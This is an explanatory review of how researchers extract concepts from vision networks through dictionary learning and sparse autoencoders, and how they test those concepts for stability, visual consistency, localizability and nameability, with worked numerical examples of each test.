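# Stability and interpretability of the concepts that vision networks learn

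## Learned concepts and the two meanings of stability

A vision network is a computer program that takes in an image as a grid of pixel values and returns an output, such as the name of the object in the picture. It learns from examples, often from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. What it learns is stored in millions of numerical weights, which mean little to a person reading them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network computes between pixels and output. One approach splits the network's internal activity into units that people might recognise, such as stripes, wheels or a dog's ear. Researchers call these units concepts. They have to test whether a given unit deserves the name, and the tests measure several properties, two of which are called "stability".

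### From pixels to activations

Each layer of the network takes numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear rule, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting list of numbers is called the layer's activations. A neuron is one entry in that list, and it "fires" when its number is high. In convolutional networks, the older design, a layer holds a coarse grid with one list of activations at each place in the image. Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and carry one list per patch. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares six vision transformers, which have 196 or 256 patches per image. Five of the six have 768 numbers for each patch. One pass through ImageNet at 196 patches per image produces about 250 million lists of activations.

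Some neurons are easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for floppy ears and wheels in the later ones. A curve neuron's top images, the ones that activate it most strongly, reliably show curves at one orientation. When the researchers rotated those images, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started firing.

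### Why researchers look for directions

The same network also has a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle trait that the three might share and concluded that there was none. An image they generated to make the neuron fire showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things.

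The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. For example, Olah and colleagues found that one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, later layers can still separate the two signals.

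Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to watch this happen. One had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere, so one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This matters less for rare features because they are seldom active at the same time.

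Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition and polysemanticity are also different. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, and the toy networks produced neurons that represented a single feature as well as neurons that represented several. A second reason to distrust single neurons doesn't depend on superposition. In parts of a transformer, nothing in the architecture favours the neuron axes over any others, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with a single neuron.

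Researchers therefore study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which that neuron has all the weight. Researchers who study directions assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a layer's activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many features found this way are substantially less mixed than individual neurons. Some concepts may not be single directions, though. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which different concepts occupy subspaces of different dimensions or interact with each other.

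### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

By 2023, researchers had several methods, under different names, for finding these directions without knowing in advance what to look for. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that these methods all solve versions of one problem, dictionary learning.

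Stack the activation lists as the rows of a table A, with one column per neuron. The task is to find two other tables, Z and D, such that

A ≈ ZD.

D is the dictionary, and each of its rows is one concept direction. Each row of Z holds the codes for one image or patch, that is, how much of each concept it contains. The method picks Z and D to make ‖A − ZD‖² small. This quantity is the sum of squared errors over all entries of the table. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that the methods "only differ in their constraints".

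| Method | Constraint | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row of Z contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Every activation belongs to exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | DDᵀ = I: directions have length 1 and stand at right angles | Lowest error for a given number of concepts, but most codes are active and some are negative |
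| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | Concepts add up like parts and never cancel; the activations must be non-negative |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Z = Ψ(A), with at most K non-zero codes per row | A small network Ψ computes the codes; D can hold many more directions than the layer has neurons |

The constraints affect what each method can find. k-means can't describe a patch that contains two things. PCA picks out whatever varies most, so it can miss a dog's head in a set of dog photographs because every photograph has one. NMF is a compromise between the two. On the last layer of ResNet50, a standard convolutional classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They still favoured NMF, because human studies had found its parts easier to interpret.

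Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has an encoder, which multiplies the activation by a weight matrix and keeps only a few of the resulting codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those few. The decoder's weights are the dictionary. An SAE trains on small batches with standard deep-learning tools, so it can handle hundreds of millions of patches. Colin and colleagues gave most of their models a dictionary of 7,680 directions for 768 neurons and allowed 38 active codes per patch.

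An invented layer with two neurons is enough to show the arithmetic. Say the dictionary holds two concepts, stripes in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and grass in the direction (1, 0), and a patch from a zebra photograph produces the activation (4.2, 1.6). A code of 2 for stripes and 3 for grass accounts for it exactly:

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 3 × (1, 0) = (1.2, 1.6) + (3, 0) = (4.2, 1.6)

The first neuron's value of 4.2 comes partly from stripes and partly from grass, so the neuron looks polysemantic on its own. k-means could not produce this split because it assigns each patch to a single concept. PCA could not either, because it requires perpendicular directions and these two are not. NMF could, and so could an SAE with K of at least 2.

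But another dictionary fits the activation just as well. It consists of the two neurons themselves, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with codes 4.2 and 1.6 and again no error. We need other patches to choose between the two dictionaries. A patch with stripes and no grass gives (0.6, 0.8), which needs one active code under the first dictionary and two under the second, so if we prefer fewer active codes, we choose stripes and grass. With thousands of directions and imperfect reconstruction, the choice is much less clear. Rocchi and colleagues describe this as non-identifiability, meaning that many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, so we can't use the error to choose between them.

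Meeting the constraints doesn't make the result meaningful to people either. Chiaburu and colleagues list the structural conditions that SAE designers aim for (many directions, nearly perpendicular, few active at once) and argue that these are at most necessary. The formula has no term for human perception. An extraction produces a candidate concept, which someone still has to check.

### Two properties called stability

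One check is to extract the concepts once and look at each of them on many images. In *MACE*, Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues (2020) presented a method that learns ten concepts for each class of a classifier and displays each as a saliency map, a heatmap of where in the image the concept is active. They wanted their concepts to have "stability", meaning that the maps for one concept should look similar across all images of the class. For example, a concept that stands for a fox's ears should highlight the ears whether the fox is near or far, facing left or right. They mostly judged this by eye, but they also took ten fox images and five concepts and found that the network's numerical summaries of any one concept were closer together than those of different concepts. We call this property visual consistency, the degree to which people see one common thing in the images that activate a concept.

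Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use "stability" differently in *Archetypal SAE*. They train an SAE twice with different random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as its starting weights) and pair up the directions in the two dictionaries as well as possible. Stability is then the average cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in the first run has no counterpart in the second; the similarity they report is 0.58. Stripes and grass in the invented layer above have a similarity of 0.6. The comparison is not quite fair, because two random directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons have a similarity close to 0, so 0.58 means that the directions are somewhat related, though they still don't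 represent the same concept. This kind of stability is recurrence, which is whether a concept turns up again when someone repeats the extraction with another seed, data sample or set of examples.

Recurrence is the more common meaning of "stability" in recent work on dictionaries. Fel and colleagues had already used the word in 2023 for agreement between concepts extracted from different subsets of the data, and Colin and colleagues use it for agreement across SAE seeds. Kumar and colleagues use "robustness" for whether the heatmap for one image survives noise or rotation of that image, a separate property that readers could easily confuse with either meaning of stability.

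A concept can be interpretable or stable without being both. An SAE might produce a direction whose top images all show a rabbit's ear and then fail to produce it on the next run. Fel and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary SAEs lose a large share of their concepts this way. PCA has no random starting point, so repeating it on the same activations returns the same directions, apart from a possible flip of sign, even if the top images are a jumble. The directions can change when the sample of images changes, and in the 2023 comparison PCA was the least stable of the three methods across subsets. A report of high recurrence is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes what was changed between runs.

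### Three requirements from 2019

Neither kind of stability determines whether a concept is useful for explaining a network. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) considered a precise definition of "concept" too hard to give, so they listed three desired properties instead. Much later work starts from this list.

The first is meaningfulness. An example of the concept should mean something on its own, and different people should associate similar meanings with it. A patch of texture or an object part has meaning on its own, but a lone pixel may not. The second is coherency, which requires examples of the concept to look alike and to differ from examples of other concepts. The third is importance. A concept is important for a class if the network needs it to be present to predict that class correctly. These criteria correspond fairly closely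 to what later studies measure as nameability (whether people can describe the concept in accurate, shared words), visual consistency, and output dependence (whether the output changes when the concept's activity changes). The list does not include recurrence, but the authors did not claim that it was complete.

Their method, ACE, is designed to satisfy all three. It cuts photographs of one class into segments at three levels of detail, feeds each segment through the network, and runs k-means on the resulting activations, treating each cluster as a concept. It then discards segments that are far from the rest of their cluster. Finally, it ranks the clusters by their TCAV score, the fraction of the class's images for which a small shift towards the concept raises the network's score for that class. TCAV does not quite match the definition, since a concept can raise the class score without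 being necessary. ACE's top concepts did well when Ghorbani and colleagues showed them to people, which might suggest that the consistent, nameable and predictive concepts are the same ones.

A neuron can behave consistently even when most people have no word for what it detects. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond where fine detail on one side meets blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. They behave as regularly as the curve detectors, but Olah and colleagues were confused by them at first. Colin and colleagues note that a feature may also fire in a predictable place yet be hard to describe, or be easy to name but hard to point to. The cat-and-car neuron has a different problem. Each of its top images is meaningful, and two people might well agree on the description "cats and cars", but the images have no one thing in common.

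Concepts that pass both of those tests can still be unimportant. Nearly every photograph of a police van contains asphalt, so asphalt forms a coherent cluster that anyone can name, but ACE ranked it as unimportant for recognising the van. *MACE* found that masking an animal's ears hardly changed the classifier's probabilities, but attributes this to the other concepts making up for the loss. If so, the network does use ears, and a test that removes one concept at a time will miss it.

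Concepts that matter to a network but that people cannot name are the hardest kind to illustrate. In the best-known surprise from ACE, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images inspected did contain a jersey. People would not have guessed this concept, but they can name it easily. Concepts without names may still exist, because training rewards a network for correct labels, not for using patterns that people have words for. Elhage and colleagues declined to define features as human-understandable properties for a similar reason, giving the example of a protein-folding network that detects a chemical structure nobody understands yet. ACE would be a poor tool for finding the visual equivalent because it computes importance only for clusters of similar segments, after removing outliers. A pattern that matters to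 the network but looks like a jumble to people may therefore never be ranked.

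## Testing whether a concept looks the same across images

Kumar and colleagues mostly judged their fox heatmaps by eye. That works for a handful of concepts, but it doesn't measure consistency, and anyone who looks at nine photographs for long enough will find something they share. To test visual consistency properly, researchers must decide which images to show, whether to mark the part that matters, what to ask people, how well people would do without understanding the concept, and how to turn their answers into a score. A bad choice on any of these can make a concept look more uniform than it is.

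### Which images to show

Most studies show people only the top images, which are a tiny part of what a concept responds to. In the SAEs that Colin and colleagues trained, the average feature is active on about 1.2 million ImageNet patches, while nine top images contain fewer than 1,800 patches in total. Even if all nine show fox ears, the weaker activations might come from tents and pointed roofs, which would make "fox ear" too narrow a description, or from things that have nothing in common with ears. People who see only the top images can't tell which is true.

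Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how far people's understanding of a unit (a single neuron or channel) extends beyond the images that activate it most. Crowd workers saw nine images that activate a unit most strongly and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new images activates it more. In the easy version, the new images also came from the two extremes, and people were right about 80% of the time for each of nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

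For two of the models, the researchers kept the same reference images but chose new images with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile for the unit. This is a small step down, since nearly 13,000 images in a set the size of ImageNet still activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy still dropped sharply, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles. When the references were synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. High accuracy on a unit in the easy version did not reliably carry over to the harder versions.

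This drop could mean that the images change in kind as activation falls, or that they show the same thing more faintly, perhaps smaller or half hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because each unit's activations form one smooth hump with no separate peak at the top. But a neuron that responds to cats at high activation and to car bonnets at medium activation could also produce a smooth hump, so the shape doesn't show that the content stays the same. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to draw images from several bands of activation and check each band for a common theme.

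The scores also depend on which concepts are tested. Colin and colleagues excluded features that are active on more than 10% of patches, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per model. They then tested the features that contributed most to predictions on 559 chosen images. Their scores therefore describe only the important features in the dictionary that are active on at most 10% of patches.

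### Crops and heatmaps

A whole photograph contains far more than the concept. If a concept's top nine images all show basketball games, people will see "basketball" in them even when the concept is the jerseys. Researchers can direct people to the relevant part by cropping each image to the region where the concept is active, or by showing the whole image with a heatmap.

Cropping an image removes distractions, but it also removes context, and choosing the crop size means guessing how large the concept is. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found concepts as small as a bike helmet and as large as a wooden texture that fills the picture. A crop sized for the helmet would show only a fragment of the texture.

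A heatmap avoids fixing a size, but people can then judge the concept only as well as the heatmap shows it. Many methods enlarge the coarse grid of activations to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell describes the spot at the same position in the picture, but Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* that nothing guarantees this in deep layers. *FaCT* avoids the problem by building the network with B-cos layers, which let researchers split each concept's activation exactly into contributions from individual pixels. Most networks don't allow this, so their heatmaps are approximations.

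Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured how heatmaps affect people's judgments. For each of 200 concepts, they showed the top ten images with heatmaps to some volunteers and without heatmaps to others. No one saw both versions of the same concept. Volunteers rated each set from 1 to 5. Heatmaps raised the ratings on average, by about half a point for concepts from an early layer. Ratings rose most for simple patterns. The rating for a concept for upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points, and the rating for a background concept rose by 3, because people had no reason to look at the background without a heatmap.

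The size of the effect is uncertain because the study split 38 volunteers into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version. The researchers also plotted separately the concepts that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Some of those scores must have been low by chance and would have risen on a second rating even without heatmaps. Still, the direction of the effect makes sense, and it means that ratings from a study with heatmaps are not comparable to ratings from a study without them.

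### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, people see several images that activate the concept and one that doesn't, in random order, and try to pick the odd one out. If the concept has a visible theme, the intruder should stand out.

Suppose ten people each see five images, one of which is an intruder. Someone who guesses is right 20% of the time, so we would expect two correct answers. Six people find it. The probability that six or more out of ten would do so by guessing is

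P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 10, which is about 0.006.

So they were almost certainly not all guessing, but the concept may still not be very consistent. The usual correction for guessing, (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, fits a case where half the people saw the theme and the other half guessed. With only ten answers, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The small probability is also weaker evidence when a researcher tests a whole dictionary of concepts. Among 1,000 concepts with no theme, about six would do this well by chance.

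The calculation assumes that the ten answers are independent, which isn't quite true if everyone sees the same five images. For example, if the intruder happens to be the only photograph taken at night, most people will pick it whatever the concept is. Showing each person a different set of images fixes this.

The choice of intruder determines how hard the test is. A random photograph makes it easy, because people can pick out a lorry among four dogs without noticing that the concept is a dog's ear. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) split a polysemantic neuron into several directions by clustering its top images. One neuron, for example, split into apples and sports. Instead of a random photograph, they used an intruder from another concept of the same neuron, so the test checked whether the split had worked. Eight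 people answered four such questions each and made no mistakes.

This shows that the concepts the researchers tested were easy to tell apart, but there were only four questions. To avoid picking favourable cases, they took the concepts from the first eight neurons. One of those neurons split into underwater scenes and scuba divers, and a question on that pair would be much harder than one on apples and sports. The researchers also chose images from those that best matched each concept, so the perfect score doesn't apply to weaker activations.

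### Rating on a scale

It is quicker to have people rate how well a set of images goes together, as the *FaCT* volunteers did. But a rating has no right answer and therefore no chance level. A generous person might give 4 to almost anything, including nine photographs picked at random. Mixing in random sets would show how each person scores images with no theme. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead compared the SAE concepts with 60 single channels from the same kind of network, and people rated the SAE concepts much higher. We can trust that difference more than the absolute ratings.

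The wording of the question also affects what people rate. The *FaCT* questionnaire asked how "interpretable and consistent" each concept was, which combines two questions. Its instructions helped steer people towards visual consistency by including an example that they could clearly see but might struggle to put into words. With a vaguer question, some people would rate whether the images look alike and others whether they could name what the images have in common.

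Ratings also reflect people's confidence, which can be misleading. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although their accuracy on it was among the lowest.

### The forced choice and its shortcut

Zimmermann and colleagues used a forced-choice task, which has a right answer and seems to have an obvious chance level of 50%. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and their main result was that larger models and larger datasets do not make units easier to interpret. For several years, this task was the standard way to compare vision models.

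Colin and colleagues showed that the real chance level is higher. In one trial they reproduce, it is hard to tell what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating ones show that the unit does not detect corn. A person can therefore rule out one of the two new images and get the trial right without any idea what the unit detects.

To see how much this matters, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, around place 25,000 of 50,000. These carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials). Neither 95% confidence interval includes 50%.

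ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have different chance levels, so their raw accuracies aren't directly comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had the higher accuracy, at 83% against 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's chance level, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead, at 27 points above chance against 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal is less certain than the baseline problem itself, because subtraction ignores that a model with a higher baseline has less room above it. If we use the same correction for guessing as in the intruder example, ResNet-50 gets (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) and ViT-B/32 gets (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), so they tie at about 57%. The control still shows that a three-point lead in this task means nothing until someone has measured the baseline for both models.

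The shortcut may also explain part of the drop with less extreme images. When both new images come from closer to the middle, the weak one looks less like the weak references, so it is harder to rule out.

### Pointing at the concept

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a clicking task, so people can't answer by ruling out the wrong alternative. People see a synthetic image, nine top images and nine heatmaps for one concept. Then they get a new photograph without a heatmap and click where they think the concept is active. This measures localizability, which is whether people can locate a concept in an image they haven't seen before. It is a stricter test than recognising a theme, because someone who has only understood "something to do with dogs" won't know whether to click on the ear or the paw.

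To score a click, the researchers look up the heatmap value at that point and compute p, the share of pixels with a value no higher than that. A click on the hottest pixel has p = 1. But the same p means different things for different concepts. If a concept is active over half the picture, landing in the top 30% of pixels is a good click. If it is active only on a small ear, most of that top 30% is still background. So they also compute p_μ, the position of the heatmap's mean value in the same ranking, and set the score there to 0.5:

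s = 0.5 · p / p_μ if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ) otherwise

Two invented concepts show the effect. One is diffuse, and its mean falls at the middle of the ranking. The other is focal, and a few very hot pixels pull its mean up to the 80th percentile.

| Click | Diffuse concept (p_μ = 0.5) | Focal concept (p_μ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| At the 70th percentile | 0.70 | 0.44 |
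| At the 90th percentile | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average over random clicks | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The last row follows from the formula, since random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ on average. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks average 0.5 only when the mean is at the middle of the ranking. Random clicks score lower on focal concepts, so this effect can't explain why models with more focal features scored higher in their results.

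Someone who has learned nothing from the references will probably click on the main object rather than at random, and a concept that matters for recognising the object will often be active there. Running the forced-choice control, with uninformative reference images, here too would show how many points people can earn this way.

The heatmap is another weak point because the clicks are scored against it. The researchers first used RISE, which covers random parts of an image many times and records how the concept's activation changes. They then rescored the same clicks with HSIC, a different method that also alters the image. All six models scored 0.06 to 0.14 points lower. The top model stayed first, but another fell from second to fourth, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.71, which isn't statistically significant with six models. The broad pattern seems to hold, but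 small differences between models depend on the choice of heatmap.

A localizability score can describe a model or a single concept, and the two need different study designs. Colin and colleagues ran 1,677 trials per model on between 545 and 1,305 features, or about one to three clicks per feature. In a pilot with 80 neurons, they found that testing more neurons gave a steadier average than testing a few neurons more often. With 60 of the 80, the average varied by only about 0.006, partly because those 60 were three quarters of the neurons that defined the reference. This design works well for comparing models, but it provides very little evidence about whether any particular feature is consistent. That would take many clicks on the same feature, on different images.

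### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then automated the forced-choice test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

Their machine interpretability score uses DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two images are. Call the strongly activating references E₊ and the weakly activating ones E₋, and the two new images q₊ and q₋. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a new image and a set of references. The predicted probability of a correct choice is

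P = σ( c · [ s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋) − s(q₋, E₊) + s(q₋, E₋) ] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and c is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the human data. The score is the average of P over 20 pairs of new images.

It predicts human results very well. Its correlation with human accuracy is 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82 across single units, because each unit's human score is based on just 30 answers and is therefore noisy. A unit with a true rate of 80% could easily come out at 70% or 90%.

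They also used the scores to predict how well people would do on units not yet tested with humans. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and ran the human experiment with 236 participants. People did better on the high-scoring units, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.85.

But the score tracks how people do on the forced-choice task, including when they succeed through the shortcut of matching the weakly activating images. If the strong references carry no information, both new images are about equally similar to them, so the two terms with E₊ cancel. The remaining difference, s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋), is positive whenever the weakly activating images look alike, so a unit can score above 50% even when its strong references are uninformative.

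Polysemantic units can also score well. If a neuron's top images are half cats and half cars, a new cat photograph will resemble the cats among the strong references and probably none of the weak ones, so both the formula and a person would answer correctly. This may partly explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between a layer's original units and two kinds of SAE features, although SAEs are meant to represent cats and cars with separate features. They also found that even an untrained network scores above chance because its units respond to colours, which means a concept can look uniform without the network having learned anything.

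Monosemanticity scores, such as the one by Pach and colleagues, address the mix of cats and cars more directly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe these scores as measuring how similar a neuron's images or crops are to each other. If a neuron's nine top crops show five cats and four cars, 16 of the 36 possible pairs match and 20 don't. If matching pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.1, the average is 0.41, about half the 0.8 that nine cats would get. The comparison includes no weakly activating images, so there is nothing to rule out.

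*FaCT* extends this idea with its C²-score. DINOv2 produces a list of numbers for every pixel of an image, and the score averages these lists, using the concept's heatmap as weights, to describe the part of the image where the concept is active. It then averages the cosine similarity of these descriptions over all pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly, and subtracts the value for a made-up concept with random heatmaps.

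The last step matters because the consistency of random heatmaps depends on which images are compared. It is 0.0005 across all of ImageNet but reaches 0.40 within a single class, because photographs of one kind of dog look alike whichever region a heatmap highlights. A concept with a raw consistency of 0.45 is therefore quite consistent if it occurs across many classes, but hardly better than random if the method applies it to only one.

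The C²-score agrees fairly well with people's ratings. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared it with the ratings of late-layer concepts in their own study, the rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20. Each person rated only about two dozen of these concepts, so each person's correlation is noisy. This is also weaker evidence than the advance predictions for the machine interpretability score, since no one used the C²-score to pick concepts and then tested them on new people. The score also doesn't solve the problem of weak activations. For each concept, the researchers used the top 5% of the images that activate it, or ten images if that was more, which goes well beyond nine top images but leaves out most of the activation range.

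### Checking against labelled parts

An older approach compares concepts with parts that people have marked in the images. It comes from part-prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing its patches with learned patterns called prototypes. Each prototype is supposed to stand for one part of an object, such as a bird's head. A prototype counts as a concept because it is a direction in the layer's activity, though the network learns it during training, so no one has to extract it afterwards.

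Huang and colleagues wanted a test that did not rely on subjective human ratings. For each test image, they draw a box of fixed size around the point where a prototype is most active and note which labelled parts fall inside it. Let a_i be the share of the class's test images in which part i falls inside the box. The prototype counts as consistent if the largest a_i reaches a threshold μ, and a network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

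For example, the box for one bird species' prototype might contain the beak in 25 of 30 test images and the crown in 22. The largest share is 25/30, or 0.83, so the prototype passes if the threshold is 0.8. A larger box would contain more parts and more prototypes would pass, so scores are comparable only when the box size and threshold are the same. Unlike the other tests, this one uses every test image of the class, including those where the prototype is barely active.

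This test misses consistent concepts that the part labels don't cover. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show concepts for grass, a ship's mast and the white stripe on a dog's face, none of which have part labels in their dataset. A prototype that always lands on the branch under the bird has an a_i of zero for every body part, so it counts as inconsistent even though anyone could see the pattern.

Huang and colleagues also define a "stability score". They add noise to each image and check whether the prototype's box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the share of images for which it does, averaged over all prototypes. The noise can be random, or an algorithm can design it to move the prototype's activation as far as possible. The score is close to what Kumar and colleagues call robustness, and it doesn't measure visual consistency or recurrence. A prototype could pass by staying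 on the beak in one image and on the tail in the next, as long as noise doesn't shift it. The branch prototype would also pass, because its box contains no labelled parts before or after the noise is added.

Later work on part-prototype networks has kept the name "stability". *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) presents a method that beats earlier ones on both scores in most of the networks tested, by 4 to 9 percentage points on consistency and by 11 to 24 on stability. The stability gain concerns noise and doesn't show whether the same prototypes would return if someone trained the network again.

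## Testing whether people can name a concept

A person can pass every test in the previous section without putting the concept into words. When researchers call a concept "nameable", they may mean that people come up with a name for it, that different people come up with the same name, or that the name fits the images that activate the concept.

Suppose a concept responds to stripes of any kind, but most of its top images show zebras. If ten people look at these images, eight might give up and two might write "zebra". Those two agree perfectly, although most people had no answer. If all ten write "zebra", the name still doesn't cover other striped things that the concept responds to, such as a shirt. If half write "stripes" and the other half "parallel lines", the names differ but both fit.

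### Counting different names

Psychologists who study how people name pictures have a standard way to measure name agreement. They show everyone the same picture, ask what it is, and work out the share of people who gave the most common name. They also compute the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave name i. Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when everyone gives the same name and rises as the answers spread out.

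Say ten people name a concept, and six answer "stripes", two "zebra" and two "grass". Then

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or about 1.37 bits.

Entropy also reflects how the people outside the majority answered:

| How ten answers split | Share giving the most common name | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.97 |
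| 6, 2, 2 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.77 |

Both numbers depend on which answers we count as the same name. If we merge "stripes" and "zebra", the split becomes eight to two and the entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.72 bits. Merging "sofa" and "couch" would be harmless because they mean the same thing, but "stripes" and "zebra" lead to different predictions about the striped shirt, so merging them hides a disagreement about the concept. It is safer to fix the merging rule before reading the answers and to report the entropy with and without merging.

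Entropy can also overstate agreement in two ways. Ten people can produce at most 3.32 bits and three people at most 1.58, so a study with fewer people per concept tends to report lower values. Psychologists usually leave "don't know" answers out of the formula, so the concept with eight blanks and two "zebra" answers scores 0, which indicates perfect agreement. Studies therefore have to separately report the share of people who had no answer.

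### Letting people form the groups

In tests of name agreement, everyone names the same set of images, so the concept is fixed in advance. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, let people decide what belongs together. They took a network that recognises bird species and, for each of 12 species, trained a small extra network to reproduce the original network's score from five features instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they then drew a heatmap for every feature that contributed substantially to the score.

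Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species, between 73 and 170, without being told which feature each one came from. They sorted the heatmaps into groups, named the groups, and set aside any heatmaps they couldn't place.

For most species, the five annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, and they largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none did. This suggests that the problem was usually the heatmap rather than one person's vocabulary. Some unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. Others made sense to the annotators, but there were too few similar heatmaps to form a group, so the unnamed share somewhat overstates how many were unintelligible.

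To compare two annotators, the researchers paired the annotators' groups by how many heatmaps they shared. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into paired groups. But only 57% of the paired groups, weighted by size, had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The figure rises to 98% if one name only has to cover part of the other, a generous rule that accepts "wing" and "wing and eye" as a match. Some of the differences may have come from labelling habits. One annotator might name only the brightest spot on a heatmap, such as the eye, while another names everything that is lit up. An entropy score would treat these as different names even when the groups were nearly identical.

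The annotators' groups also differed from the network's features. On average, the most common group for each feature contained 77% of its named heatmaps for the red-winged blackbird, but only 37% for the common tern. So a concept may be hard to name because people would have divided the images differently. The study is small, and all of its images show birds, so the percentages may not carry over to other networks.

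### Comparing whole descriptions

Two people rarely describe a concept in exactly the same words, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Colin and colleagues asked for one-sentence descriptions and compared them with a sentence encoder, a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Their agreement score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of descriptions of the same concept.

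The ten answers from the entropy example form 45 pairs. In 17 of them both people gave the same word, which counts as 1. Say the encoder gives 0.6 to "stripes" with "zebra" and 0.2 to either of them with "grass". The score is then

(17 × 1 + 12 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.2) / 45 = 0.61

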